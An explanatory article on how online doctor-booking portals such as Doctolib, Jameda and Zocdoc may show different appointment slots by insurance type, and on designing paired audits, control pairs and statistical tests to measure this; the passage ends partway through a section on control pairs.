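# Auditing online appointment-booking portals for insurance-dependent slot availability

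## How online booking portals decide which appointments to show

An online booking portal is a website or app where patients find a doctor and book an appointment without phoning the practice. Examples include Zocdoc in the United States and Doctolib and Jameda, the two most visited portals in Germany. Patients on all three can state which insurance they have, and their answer may change which doctors, dates and types of appointment they see. Often this is harmless, because the doctor has no contract with the patient's insurer. But a practice can also accept patients with different types of insurance and still offer one group earlier dates.

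Outsiders can test whether a portal's available appointments depend on insurance by running the same search as differently insured patients and comparing the results. Few have done so yet, and the direct evidence comes from one American study from 2018, one Berlin study from 2026 and some German consumer tests. Interpreting these results requires understanding how free time in a doctor's calendar does or doesn't become an appointment that patients see online.

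Many patients now depend on the appointments that booking portals show them. In Germany, at least one practice in four takes online bookings and half the population has made one, according to *Onlinevermittlung von Arztterminen regulieren und Alternativen sicherstellen* (2025), a position paper from the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv). The federation also commissioned a survey of 1,000 internet users in October 2024, which found that 382 had booked through a platform in the previous twelve months. Of those 382, 51 percent had done so only because they could not make the appointment by telephone, so the appointments shown online were close to the only ones available to them.

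Doctolib claims 20 million users in Germany (Basic Thinking, 2025), but only about 12.6 percent of Berlin's registered specialists offered appointments to statutory patients on the platform in early 2025, as Kreuzenbeck and Angerer (2026) estimated in *How Online Scheduling Platforms Affect Insurance-Based Disparities in Access*. They regard this figure as a lower bound. In the United States, Zocdoc reports more than 250,000 providers and "millions" of patients a month on its company page *Structured Information for AI Systems* (March 2026). The company's counts do not show what share of American practices or patients book this way.

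### The insurance groups

Everyone in Germany must have health insurance. *There is no one who helps you with it*, a study of German patients with long COVID, explains that most people, especially employees, must join statutory health insurance (SHI), while civil servants, the self-employed and some others may choose private health insurance (PHI). About 11 percent of the population has PHI. Patients can see a specialist without a referral from a general practitioner, so a booking portal is a natural place to start. They can also pay for a visit themselves, whatever insurance they have. The portals show these self-pay appointments alongside insured ones, which causes much confusion.

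In the United States, the relevant comparison is between commercial insurance, which private companies sell to employers and individuals, and Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients use insurance for 97 percent of Zocdoc bookings, according to *Want to Grow Your Practice?*, the company's article for doctors. Commercial plans account for most of these bookings, followed by Medicaid and then Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65. German portals are far easier to audit because patients there usually choose between two insurance categories, while American patients choose a named plan from about 20,000.

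### One search, from first click to confirmation

The fullest public record of a booking is vzbv's *Marktcheck Arztterminportale* (2025). In February 2025, vzbv's testers posed as adult SHI patients new to the practice and looked for a general practitioner, a gynaecologist and a skin cancer screening in one district of Berlin and one of Hamburg. They examined up to ten results per search on Doctolib and Jameda, for a total of 80 results.

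The patient enters a specialty or a doctor's name in one text field and a location in another. Jameda users first choose between an in-person visit and a video consultation. On Doctolib, a patient who wants something specific, such as a skin cancer screening, has to type it in the specialty field, because no later filter narrows the results by reason for the visit.

Jameda lets patients filter by "statutory" or "private" insurance, and SHI patients can choose to include self-pay services. Doctolib had a switch for showing only appointments under statutory insurance, and testers found it already on. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, the city's consumer advice centre, warns, however, that a first, unfiltered search will usually show appointments for both statutory and private patients. The two accounts may describe different dates or portals, so recording the filter's state at every search is safer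 for an auditor than relying on either. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer found that Doctolib offered no choice between SHI and PHI for dentistry and orthodontics.

Each search result is a listing, meaning one entry for a clinician or practice at one location. Dates and times appear beside the name and address. Each is a slot, meaning one bookable time with one clinician, at one place, for one type of visit. Listings do not correspond one to one with doctors. The testers saw a single appointment twice, once under the doctor's name and once under the practice's. Fifteen of the 80 listings showed no times. Some of these carried a notice that the practice releases appointments in stages, and others that only existing patients can book online.

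Clicking on a time opens the booking form, where patients say whether they have been to the practice before and choose a visit type, the reason for the appointment, from a list set by the practice. At this step, many listings that showed a time turn out not to have a suitable appointment. Of the 20 Doctolib listings for skin cancer screening, 16 showed a time, but the testers could have booked the screening at only seven. At five, the visit type was missing or the testers could not select it, and at four it was offered only as a self-pay service.

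At 23 of the 29 listings where a suitable booking was possible, the patient first had to accept notices, for example about age limits, earlier test results or a fee for missing the appointment. Some practices also asked for further details, such as age or cold symptoms. Both portals require a user account. The testers stopped just before the last click, which confirms the booking.

Only 29 of the 65 listings that displayed a time led to a suitable appointment. The others failed for reasons including unsuitable visit types, self-pay appointments and practices that take only private patients (Jameda listed some of these practices even with the statutory filter on). Counting every listing that showed a time would therefore have more than doubled the number where an SHI patient could book a suitable appointment. The test was small, covered only two city districts and had no private patient for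 comparison, but it does show that an auditor has to click through the listings instead of counting displayed times.

### Where the slots come from

Every slot starts as free time in a practice's calendar. Doctolib (2024) defines the calendar, the online-booking module and the practice's public profile as one product in its terms for practices. It advertises that the calendar updates as soon as a patient books or staff enter an appointment. Zocdoc instead connects to a practice's existing software, through more than 175 integrations with electronic record systems.

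The practice decides what patients may book online, so free time in its calendar does not always appear as a slot. Doctolib promises specialists this control in an undated brochure, *Doctolib für Fachärzt:innen*. The German scheduling vendor samedi explains the individual settings in short guides. Staff create a visit type as a reusable template and tick a box to make it bookable online (*Erstellen einer Terminart*). They also set when patients can book it and for how long, how often, from what age and under which insurance (*Terminarten*). A quota can cap the number of bookings for a visit type, and each booking uses one unit unless staff give it a higher value (*Verknüpfen eines Kontingents mit einer Terminart*).

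The samedi guide *Versicherungsstatus* explains the insurance setting. Staff can open a visit type to everyone or restrict it to statutory patients, private patients, self-payers or a combination of these. They can also restrict it to members of one or more named insurers. These restrictions are the simplest form of filtering rule, showing a slot to one insurance group and hiding it from another. A second setting determines whether patients enter only their type of insurance or also their insurer. A practice can also reserve slots for private patients and, from a chosen deadline onwards, let statutory patients book any that are left.

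According to that guide, a practice can make the insurance restriction "soft" for appointments that staff enter themselves, so the software highlights a mismatch but still lets the receptionist book. For online bookings, the software always enforces the restriction. An SHI patient who finds nothing on the portal might therefore still get an appointment by phone, which matters when comparing online results with telephone studies.

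Doctolib's own documents are less detailed but consistent with this. Its checklist for dental practices, *Mehr Erleichterung, mehr Wirtschaftlichkeit und eine optimale Gesundheitsversorgung*, links to a help article on setting up visit types for "separate insurance types". In an edition for osteopaths and *Heilpraktiker* (licensed practitioners of alternative medicine), Doctolib advises them to open every reason for a visit to self-payers and private patients. That advice makes sense only if a practice can open and close visit types by insurance group. Neither document shows how many practices use the setting, and Kreuzenbeck and Angerer found no insurance choice for dental patients in Berlin, even though the dental checklist links to the help article.

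The evidence on Jameda covers only the filter that patients see. Zocdoc's public documents describe a search by insurance plan and a check of whether the doctor is in that plan's network. These features concern which doctors the plan covers, not which hours a doctor keeps free. The documents describe no setting that would let a practice offer different times to different insurance groups, so they would not explain a difference in the times shown to Medicaid and commercial patients for the same doctor.

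### Why a practice might prefer one group

Money is the obvious reason to make appointment slots depend on insurance. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer write that private health insurance generally pays more than statutory health insurance, and under looser regulation. Medicaid usually pays doctors less than commercial insurance does. None of these sources gives a current figure for either gap, so we can't tell from them how strong the incentive is.

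Suppose, for illustration, that a visit brings in 100 euros from a private patient and 50 from a statutory one, and that a statutory patient would take any open slot at once. If the practice opens the slot to everybody, it earns 50 euros. If it reserves the slot for private patients, it earns 100 euros with probability *q*, the chance that one of them books in time, and otherwise nothing. Its average earnings from reserving are therefore 100*q* euros, which is more than 50 when *q* is above one half. In general, the threshold for *q* is the lower fee divided by the higher one. If the fees are equal, the threshold is one, so reserving never earns more. The wider the gap between the fees, the longer it makes financial sense to hold a slot for private patients. As the day approaches, *q* falls, and at some point the practice earns more on average by opening the slot to everyone.

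All this assumes that the practice has more patients than slots, because a doctor whose slots would otherwise go unfilled loses nothing by offering them to both groups.

Doctolib recommends that dentists make a very similar calculation, but by type of treatment. It advises them to keep implants and other high-value services bookable at all times, and to open less lucrative treatments only if the time is still free, say, a week beforehand. The company promises up to 5,400 euros of extra revenue a month, but it derived that figure from the top tenth of general practices among its customers, so it may not apply to dentists. Practices also pay for the service, at 139 euros a month per doctor according to the brochure for specialists. vzbv argues that such portals put the financial interests of practices and operators first and that patients will tend to lose out without regulation. The fee and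 the advice lend that argument some support, but they don't show whether practices follow the advice.

Providers may favor private patients for reasons besides fees. According to *The influence of insurance status on waiting times*, a 2009 study of German hospitals, private patients are healthier and richer on average, so they carry less risk of unreimbursed costs, and they react more strongly to long waits. On Zocdoc, however, doctors who do not take five of the most common plans receive 44 percent fewer bookings than those who take them all, by the company's figures. This is only a correlation, and the company wants doctors to list more plans. Still, a practice with gaps to fill has a reason to welcome patients whose insurance pays less.

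### Marketplaces and a health system's own portal

Zocdoc, Doctolib and Jameda are marketplaces that anyone can search, and they list many competing practices. A hospital group's patient portal works differently, though its calendar page may look much the same. Ganguli, Orav and colleagues (2020) studied one such portal, which used software from the records company Epic, at 17 primary care practices of a Boston medical center in *Patient and Visit Characteristics Associated With Use of Direct Scheduling*. Patients could book only with a doctor or nurse practitioner they had already seen, 2 to 90 days ahead, and only at times the practice or clinician had released.

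In the year to March 2019, 8.1 percent of the 62,080 patients studied booked a visit that way. Of those who did, 85.4 percent had commercial insurance, compared with 72.3 percent of those who did not. These numbers are old, come from one institution, and describe who used the service, not which appointments each patient saw. An outsider could hardly have checked which appointments patients saw, because only patients with a previous visit can book, and the health system already has their insurance on file, so an auditor cannot switch it between two searches. For this reason, portal audits examine marketplaces.

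### Who sets the rule, and what reaches the screen

Practice staff manually enter every restriction described so far. A learned model, which is software that derives its rules from past data, could also restrict slots. For example, it might predict which patients will miss their appointments and offer them fewer times. Its results could differ by insurance even if insurance is not an input, as long as other details about the patient predict it well. samedi's guide to insurance settings and Doctolib's checklists mention no such model for choosing slots. Zocdoc has an AI telephone assistant, Zo, which the company says completes up to 70 percent of scheduling calls without staff. Basic Thinking reported that Doctolib has changed its privacy policy so that it can train AI models on user data. These facts are not evidence that a model decides which patients see which slots, but they give an auditor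 reason not to assume that a receptionist decides.

An SHI patient who finds no free time at a listing cannot tell why from the portal. The calendar may be full, the visit type may be closed to statutory or to new patients, a quota may be used up, or the practice may not have released the date yet. The times that do appear may be only a selection. With one of samedi's settings, the patient sees a limited number of the free times, chosen so that new appointments sit next to existing ones and leave fewer gaps (samedi's *Filter zur Terminvergabe vs. Verfügbarkeiten von Terminarten*). A short list of times is therefore poor evidence that a doctor is busy. If a private patient searches moments later and finds a free time at the same listing for the same type of visit, a full calendar is no longer a likely explanation for the SHI patient's result.

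## Measuring whether availability depends on insurance

Two patients with different insurance can see different availability for the same listing. One may see no times, only later times, or a single time when the other sees ten. An auditor needs a definition of these differences that covers all three cases before measuring any of them.

The simplest approach is to treat availability as a set of slots. Let *S*(listing, profile, visit type, query time) be the slots a patient could book at one listing, where the profile is everything the patient has told the portal, including insurance. Availability depends on insurance if *S* changes, even by one slot, when the auditor changes the insurance in the profile and holds everything else fixed. An auditor can only approximate this comparison, because real searches happen moments apart and another patient may book a slot in between.

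A practice may have set up two visit types for the same consultation, one for statutory and one for private patients. An auditor who holds the visit type fixed by matching names would never compare the two. Matching visit types by medical purpose is safer, as is treating two slots as the same if they have the same clinician, place and starting time.

Under this definition, availability depends on insurance whenever the sets differ, even if the only reason is that the doctor has no contract with one patient's insurer.

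### Displayed slots and bookable slots

*S* should contain only slots that the patient can book under their own insurance. vzbv's testers could book a suitable appointment at fewer than half of the listings that displayed a time, and there is no reason to expect the same shortfall for private patients. *Landgericht Berlin*, a report on the German news site Netzpolitik, describes one cause. A Berlin court found that Doctolib misled patients by showing self-pay appointments under its statutory-insurance filter and mentioning the cost only shortly before booking. Doctolib has appealed. If an auditor counted those times as available to statutory patients, a practice that treats only private patients and self-payers would appear equally open to everyone. Auditors can avoid this mistake by recording displayed and bookable slots separately.

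### Listings that show one group nothing

Economists would divide the difference in availability between two groups into an extensive and an intensive margin. The extensive margin is the difference in whether patients see any slots at a listing. The intensive margin is the difference in the dates and number of slots at listings where patients from both groups see some.

The usual measure of the extensive margin is the share of listings with at least one slot, computed separately for each insurance profile. The denominator should include every listing that appears for either profile, because a portal may omit a listing from one profile's results. This share is crude because a listing with one slot five months away counts the same as a listing with fifty slots next week.

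Waiting times are more informative, but an auditor can compare them only where both patients have a slot, which can exclude many listings. For *Auditing Access to Specialty Care for Children with Public Insurance*, a telephone study of children's specialists in Cook County, Illinois, research assistants posing as mothers called 273 clinics twice in 2010, once with public and once with private insurance. Of these clinics, 179 refused the publicly insured caller, 29 refused the privately insured caller, and 89 accepted both. These counts imply that 155 clinics, or 57 percent, accepted only the privately insured caller. Publicly insured children waited 22 days longer on average, but that figure covers only the 89 clinics that accepted both.

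In Germany, by contrast, insurance affected waits more than whether practices offered an appointment. In *Cream Skimming by Health Care Providers and Inequality in Health Care Access*, Werbeck, Wübker and Ziebarth (2021) had the same hypothetical patient call 991 practices in 36 counties. Practices were only 4 percent more likely to offer a private patient an appointment, but statutory patients who were offered one waited twice as long. Measuring only waits would have revealed the main inequality in Germany but missed the main one in Illinois.

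Exclusion rules can remove the extensive margin (whether each group can get any appointment) from the data. *Waiting times for elective treatments according to insurance status*, an earlier German telephone audit, excluded 61 of 189 practices, 13 of them because they served only private patients. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer screened 1,867 listings in Berlin and kept the 492 with at least one slot for each profile. The 1,375 excluded listings included some with no online booking and every listing open to only one group.

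This restriction makes sense because comparing a practice with itself removes the differences between practices. But *Online Scheduling and the Digital Front Door to Unequal Care* (Joo, Wu and Liao, August 2026), a commentary on the Berlin study, points out that the resulting waiting times mainly concern the intensive margin and warns against reading them as a complete measure of the gap in access.

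The restriction can make the average gap in waiting times shrink when statutory patients' access gets worse. Suppose statutory patients wait 10 days longer than private patients at one listing and 60 days longer at another, for an average gap of 35 days. If the second listing then stops offering statutory patients any slots, it leaves the sample and the average gap falls to 10 days.

An auditor can keep every listing in the analysis by calculating, for each patient profile, the share of listings that offer a first slot within 7 days, 14 days, 30 days and so on. Listings with no slots count in the denominator but not the numerator. Plotting these shares against the number of days gives one rising curve per profile. The height at which a curve levels off gives the extensive margin, which is the share of listings that offer any slot, and an earlier rise indicates shorter waits.

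### How soon, how many and how far

The first-available wait is the number of days from the query to the earliest slot. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer used it as their main outcome. It is useful and reproducible, as they argue, but it depends on a single slot. If a patient cancels tomorrow's appointment, a doctor who is otherwise full for two months will have a first-available wait of one day.

For this reason, clinics that monitor their own waits usually count the days to the third available slot. Nova Scotia Health (2022) calls this third-next-available wait the "gold standard". All eleven studies reviewed in *Interventions to reduce wait times for primary care appointments* (Ansell, Crispo and colleagues, 2017) used it. In the method described in the Alberta Medical Association's *Third next available appointment (TNA)*, staff check at the same time each week, look only at the shortest type of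 appointment and include days when the clinic is closed. They ignore "carve outs", which are slots that patients can book only for a specific reason. In the association's example, a count that starts at 10 a.m. on Tuesday reaches the third slot the following Monday, a wait of 6 days.

An insurance auditor has to include carve-outs, despite the rule to ignore them, because slots reserved for private patients are a kind of carve-out and are what the auditor is looking for. The measure is also undefined when a patient sees fewer than three slots, which is most likely to happen in the group with worse access.

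The third-next-available wait reflects only part of patients' experience. *Association Between Clinic-Reported Third Next Available Appointment and Patient-Reported Access* (Shah, Latifovic and colleagues, 2022) compared it with 1,502 survey responses from patients of 56 Toronto doctors. For each extra week of third-next-available wait, the share of patients who rated their wait for a regular appointment as good or excellent fell by about 7 percentage points. The researchers found no association with four other aspects of access, including whether patients could get a same-day or next-day appointment when sick.

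Counting the slots within 14 or 30 days measures how much choice patients have as well as how soon they can be seen. Nova Scotia Health recommends a similar measure, "future open capacity", for practices whose third-next-available wait has settled at zero. Fixed time limits are common in health care. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has judged access by whether a returning patient got an appointment within 14 days of the date they wanted, according to *Managing access to primary care clinics using robust scheduling templates* (2019). Any limit is somewhat arbitrary, since a 14-day count excludes a slot on day 15. An auditor should therefore choose the limit before seeing the data.

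The overlap between the two sets is the number of slots both patients see, divided by the number that at least one of them sees. It equals one when the sets are identical and zero when they share nothing. This measure is the closest to the definition, because any value below one means availability differs. But it does not show which group has the advantage, and it does not account for dates.

Distance to the nearest bookable doctor describes a whole area, so an auditor computes it across listings. It can reveal a gap that waiting times do not. According to Kreuzenbeck and Angerer's summary of the American portal study, Medicaid patients could get appointments just as soon but had to travel farther. Because the nearest doctor may have nothing free for five months, it makes sense to count only doctors with a slot within, say, 14 days.

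None of these measures covers the time of day. *Evaluating the network adequacy of vision care services for children in Arizona* reported no significant difference in waits between commercial insurance and the state's Medicaid program, with a median of 7 days for both. Yet 19.5 percent of practices told the commercial caller they had appointments available all day, compared with 4.2 percent for the Medicaid caller. This difference matters to parents who cannot leave work in the morning, and an auditor could detect it by saving the starting times of the available slots.

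### Two listings with the same 30-day gap

Joo and colleagues use an example to show why the first-available wait is not enough. Two listings each offer a private patient an appointment in 10 days and a statutory patient one in 40 days. One listing has only those two appointments, while the other also has many private appointments between them.

In an example with invented dates, listing A shows the private patient one slot, on day 10, and the statutory patient one slot, on day 40. Listing B shows the private patient 12 slots, on days 10, 12, 14, 17, 19, 21, 24, 26, 28, 31, 35 and 40, and the statutory patient only the slot on day 40. Both practices are 2 km from the patients' homes.

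| Measure (private / statutory) | Listing A | Listing B |
|---|---|---|
| Any slot | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| First-available wait | 10 / 40 days | 10 / 40 days |
| Third-next-available wait | none / none | 14 days / none |
| Slots within 14 days | 1 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Slots within 30 days | 1 / 0 | 9 / 0 |
| Overlap of the two sets | 0 of 2 slots (0%) | 1 of 12 slots (8%) |
| Distance to a bookable doctor | 2 / 2 km | 2 / 2 km |

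The gap in first-available wait is 30 days at both listings, and neither has a gap in the extensive margin or the distance. The slot counts do distinguish the listings, because within 30 days the private patient has one more slot at A and nine more at B. The third-next-available wait exists in only one of the four cases, so no difference can be calculated, but the missing values are worth reporting. The overlap is higher at B only because B happens to open its last slot to everyone, so it misleadingly makes A look like the more unequal listing.

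The value of the extra slots depends on how flexible the patient is. Suppose a patient has a 50 percent chance of being able to attend any given slot, independently of the others. Before day 40, A offers private patients one slot and B offers them 11, so a private patient's chance of getting an appointment before then is 50 percent at A and more than 99.9 percent at B. A statutory patient's chance is zero at both.

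Kreuzenbeck and Angerer did not count the slots, so their results can't show whether Berlin's listings are more like A or B. An auditor who saves every slot in both sets can compute any of these measures later.

### Fewer slots but an earlier first date

Even when availability clearly depends on insurance, the measures sometimes give different answers about which patient is better off. Suppose a statutory patient sees one slot, on day 3, while a private patient sees ten slots on different days from day 8 to day 20. Someone in pain who can come at any time would prefer the statutory offer, because the appointment is five days sooner. Someone who works shifts and has an even chance of making any given slot would probably prefer the private offer, because it raises the chance of getting an appointment from 50 percent to 99.9 percent.

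There is some evidence that patients' preferences differ. In one survey covered by Ansell and colleagues, younger patients tended to prefer same-day appointments, while older patients seemed to prefer booking ahead. Shah and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation for one of their results, that some patients choose to wait longer for a doctor they prefer.

An auditor can often still rank the two offers without knowing what a patient prefers. To do so, the auditor counts the slots each patient has seen by day 1, by day 2 and so on. If one patient is sometimes ahead and never behind, that patient has the better offer, at least if the times of day are equally convenient. The private patient has the better offer by this test at both A and B. In the harder case, the statutory patient is ahead from day 3 to day 7 and the private patient overtakes later, so the auditor should report both facts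 and leave the offers unranked. Such cases may well occur. The statutory profile had the earlier first date at 37 of the 492 Berlin listings, but without slot counts we can't tell whether it also had fewer slots.

### From a free slot to a visit

Even a complete record of slots shows only the opportunity to book, as Kreuzenbeck and Angerer note about their own results. Patients can also accept a cancellation, request an urgent slot or phone the practice, and the two insurance groups may not be equally able or willing to do so.

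Many patients still have to book by phone. In a sample of 463 New York ophthalmologists, only about 25 percent offered online booking, and 9.3 percent offered it through Zocdoc, according to *Wait Times for Scheduling Appointments for Prevention of Macrovascular and Microvascular Complications*. Not every booking leads to a visit, either. Four of the studies that Ansell and colleagues reviewed reported missed-appointment rates, which ranged from about 3 to 16 percent before the practices changed their scheduling.

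Practices can calculate actual waits from their own records. MGMA, an American association for managers of medical practices, discusses one such measure, "days to schedule", which is based on booked appointments. It can show the average wait for patients with a given type of insurance, but it mixes what the practice offered with what patients chose. For example, annual check-ups that patients deliberately book far ahead make the average wait look longer. An outside auditor can see what each group could have booked, but has no record of what patients chose or whether they came.

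## Comparing two profiles that differ only in insurance

A paired test runs the same search under two profiles that differ only in insurance. But two searches can return different slots even when both patients have the same insurance, so most of the effort goes into keeping such differences rare and measuring how many remain.

### What auditors learned from online shops

Researchers developed this method on shopping sites and search engines. An early study, *Detecting price and search discrimination on the Internet*, used invented customer profiles to look for shops that varied their prices or steered some customers towards different products. Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues (2013), in *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce*, then used a browser extension to collect the prices that 340 people saw as they shopped, and systematically checked the shops where prices varied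 most.

Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014) point out in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* that neither study ran duplicate accounts with identical settings. In their own tests, they sent the same searches to 16 shopping and travel sites from automated browsers that differed in one feature, such as the operating system, and always ran one of the settings twice. On Expedia, the two identical browsers never got matching results. Without the duplicate, the researchers might have attributed differences in results to the operating system. The site was running an experiment that used a cookie (a small file that lets a site recognize a returning browser) to sort visitors at random into groups, and one group's results differed from the others' by more than 60 percent.

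A site's random price experiments can still distort a comparison of two profiles. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), shoppers added the same groceries to their Instacart baskets at the same time and took screenshots. Instacart offered 74 percent of the items at more than one price, but age, race, gender and income did not explain who paid more. If the test had used only one older and one younger shopper, a random price difference could easily have been mistaken for age discrimination. Instacart ended the program that December, according to the Associated Press report *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

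### Running a paired test

The auditor first searches under both profiles and combines the results, so that the sample does not depend on insurance. After merging duplicates, the auditor draws a random sample within each specialty. This is slower than taking the first results, as vzbv did, but it avoids favoring the listings near the top, which on Doctolib tend to have earlier appointments.

The auditor also chooses a visit type in advance, such as "first consultation, new patient", and a fallback for practices that do not offer it. If only one profile can select the preferred type, switching just the other profile to the fallback would compare two different appointments. It is better to record the missing type as a difference and then test the fallback under both profiles.

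The profiles should have the same age, sex and postcode, and both should be new to the practice and to the portal. The auditor then needs to confirm that the portal has registered each profile's insurance. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 20 accounts to appear left-leaning or right-leaning, checked whether TikTok's recommendations had changed accordingly, and dropped the accounts that still failed after retraining. This check is much easier on a booking portal, where a screenshot of the selected insurance is enough.

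Ideally, two browsers query the listing at the same moment, one with each insurance profile. A single tester has to alternate between the profiles and should vary which one goes first. The tester could run four queries at one-minute intervals in the order P, S, S, P, where P is private and S is statutory. This gives two paired tests, one in each order. The two identical statutory queries in the middle show how much the results change when the insurance stays the same. The next listing gets S, P, P, S. Within each listing, the private and statutory queries are sent at the same time on average, so if slots disappear at a steady rate, the order doesn't favor either group.

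For each query, the auditor saves a screenshot, the page's code, the time and the filter settings. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), researchers using test accounts on TikTok and Instagram also saved the full response sent to the browser, which can contain details that a screenshot misses. Months later, they looked for the same posts through the platforms' official data interfaces and counted any that had since disappeared as missing. Slots disappear much faster than posts, so the auditor cannot go back later for a page that wasn't saved.

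The auditor stops at the last screen before confirmation, so no practice loses an appointment. An unfinished booking could still distort the test if the portal holds a slot while a patient fills in the form, because that slot would then be missing from the second profile's results. The auditor can check for this by opening a slot in one browser and looking for it in another.

### Other reasons for different results

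The more time passes between the two queries, the more likely it is that a real patient books a slot in between. Suppose patients book slots at a busy listing at random times, on average once every two hours. The chance of a booking between the queries is then less than 1 percent if they are one minute apart, but 95 percent if they are six hours apart. Running both searches on the same day, as the Berlin team did, may therefore not be close enough for a busy practice, though bookings made between the searches are unlikely to explain a gap of several weeks.

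According to vzbv, Doctolib says the order of its search results changes every hour. A tester who reads through the results as a private patient and an hour later as a statutory one could therefore miss a listing that has moved to another page. Testers can avoid this by opening each listing at its own web address and searching by name for any that seem to be missing.

Duplicate listings can also create false differences if one search shows an appointment under the doctor's name and the other shows it under the practice's. Matching slots by clinician, place and start time solves this.

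Earlier activity can affect later results. Hannák and colleagues found that the travel site Priceline reordered its hotels for users who had clicked on or booked cheap rooms. Even a single search can affect the next one. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues searched Google for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop "urban outfitters", and the results included the shop's branches in Hawaii. This effect disappeared after ten minutes, so they waited eleven between searches. *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces* (2020), an audit of Amazon, used a gap of 20 minutes.

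Using a private browsing window does not reliably replace waiting between searches. For *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024), a researcher looked for train tickets to Manchester and then searched for "best pizza places". A Manchester result appeared in both normal and private windows. There is no evidence on whether earlier searches affect later ones in this way on booking portals. An auditor can test this by running a search on its own, then repeating it immediately after a different search.

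Location and device are easier to control. In the web-search study, only being logged in and the location of the user's IP address changed the results by more than the background noise. Both profiles should therefore connect from the same place and enter the same location in the search field. They should also use the same browser and type of device, because in the 2014 study Home Depot's website showed almost entirely different products to desktop and mobile browsers on most days. vzbv tested only the websites of Doctolib and Jameda, so its results may not hold for their apps, which need a separate paired test.

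Site experiments are the hardest to deal with because an outsider cannot see them. On Expedia, a browser that deleted its cookies after every search was assigned to a random group each time, and 62 percent of its results matched the largest group. This suggests that starting every query with fresh cookies is a partial remedy for logged-out tests, since an experiment will then sometimes favor one profile and sometimes the other, instead of favoring the same one at every listing.

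### Control pairs, swaps and fresh accounts

An auditor cannot remove every false difference but can count them by running control pairs, which are two queries with identical insurance. Any difference within a control pair must have a cause other than insurance. Hannák and colleagues compared the Google results of 200 real users with those of fresh accounts, and the fresh accounts with each other. After subtracting the differences among the fresh accounts, they attributed 11.7 percent of results to personalization.

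A control pair must match the paired test in everything except insurance. If the private and statutory queries come from separate accounts one minute apart, the two control queries should too. Querying twice from one account would miss any experiment in which the portal treats accounts differently.

Control pairs show how often false differences occur, but not which differences are false. To make a claim about a particular practice, the auditor has to repeat the test there. If chance produces a private-only result 2.5 percent of the time, it would produce three in a row in about one of every 64,000 sets of three tests. This assumes that the tests are independent, which they are not if the site is running an experiment that lasts through all three.

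To check whether lasting differences between the two accounts explain the result, the auditor swaps their insurance and runs the test again. If the earlier appointments move with the private insurance, the accounts themselves are not the explanation. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer did this for the first 20 listings in each specialty because their two profiles also differed in age and sex. The dates moved with the insurance every time.

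If a portal fixes an account's insurance at registration, the auditor needs several new accounts for each type of insurance. With one private and one statutory account, there is a 50 percent chance that the private one is treated better even if insurance has no effect. With three of each, assigned at random, there are 20 ways to choose which three are private, so the chance that they happen to be the three best-treated accounts is 5 percent. With four of each, it falls to 1.4 percent.

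In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) did this on a much larger scale on X. They invented 14 users and gave each one 80 accounts, split at random into four groups of 20. The age, gender or location visible to X differed between groups, while an AI model decided what each account liked and followed, using the same instructions for all 80. Booking tests do not need an AI model for this, because the auditor can give every account the same list of queries. The team also checked whether they had lost more data in some groups than in others, since X sometimes locks accounts. The same check applies to booking tests, because if a portal blocked more of the statutory accounts, an auditor might mistake the missing results for missing slots.

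### Scraping, accounts or testing by hand

There are three main ways to collect the data. A program can scrape the portal without logging in, loading the pages and extracting the slots automatically. The auditor can use paired accounts to continue as a registered patient. In a manual walk-through, a person follows every booking and reads what appears on the screen.

| Method | What it can see | What it may miss | Practical scale |
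|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out scraping | Search results and displayed slots under each insurance filter | Anything after the login, and differences between visitors and members | Thousands of listings, many times over |
| Paired accounts | The booking form up to confirmation | Listings queried after the portal locks an account | Hundreds or thousands of listings |
| Manual walk-through | Notices, confusing labels and self-pay offers | Brief changes in availability | Dozens or hundreds of listings |

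How much a logged-out program can collect depends on when the portal asks the patient to log in. Logging in can also change what a site offers. On the travel site Cheaptickets, members saw different prices for about 5 percent of hotels, and those prices were 12 dollars lower on average.

Testing by hand is slow, and vzbv took four days to collect 80 results. Recruiting volunteers is faster, but some of the data is lost. Of the 437 people who reported Instacart prices, only 193 provided usable submissions. Volunteers also have different histories and locations, so they are better for discovering a problem than for isolating the effect of insurance.

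A good compromise is to scrape every listing in the sample and check a random subset by hand under both profiles to see what share of the displayed slots each profile can book.

### Testing whether one group sees more listings with a slot

Suppose an auditor tests 400 listings, with these invented results:

| | Statutory patient has a slot | Statutory patient has none |
|---|---|---|
| **Private patient has a slot** | 200 | 60 |
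| **Private patient has none** | 10 | 130 |

The private patient can book at 260 listings (65 percent) and the statutory patient at 210 (52.5 percent). McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 70 listings where the two patients got different answers. If insurance had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to favor either patient, like a coin toss. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

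(60 − 10)² / (60 + 10) = 50² / 70 ≈ 35.7

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level. The chance that 70 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly is less than one in a billion.

Listings where both patients got the same answer contribute nothing to the test, as *Power for McNemar's Test* (2026) explains. If more such listings brought the sample to 4,000, the statistic would still be 35.7, but the gap would fall from 12.5 percentage points to 1.25. The auditor should therefore also report the gap and its 95 percent confidence interval, which here runs from about 9 to 16 points.

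### How control pairs change the result

Now suppose the auditor runs a control pair at each of the 400 listings and finds 20 mismatches (5 percent). In half of them only the first query returns a slot, and in the other half only the second does. Chance alone would then produce about 10 private-only and 10 statutory-only listings in the paired test. That accounts for all of the statutory-only listings, so there is no evidence that any practice favors statutory patients, but chance does not explain about 50 of the private-only listings.

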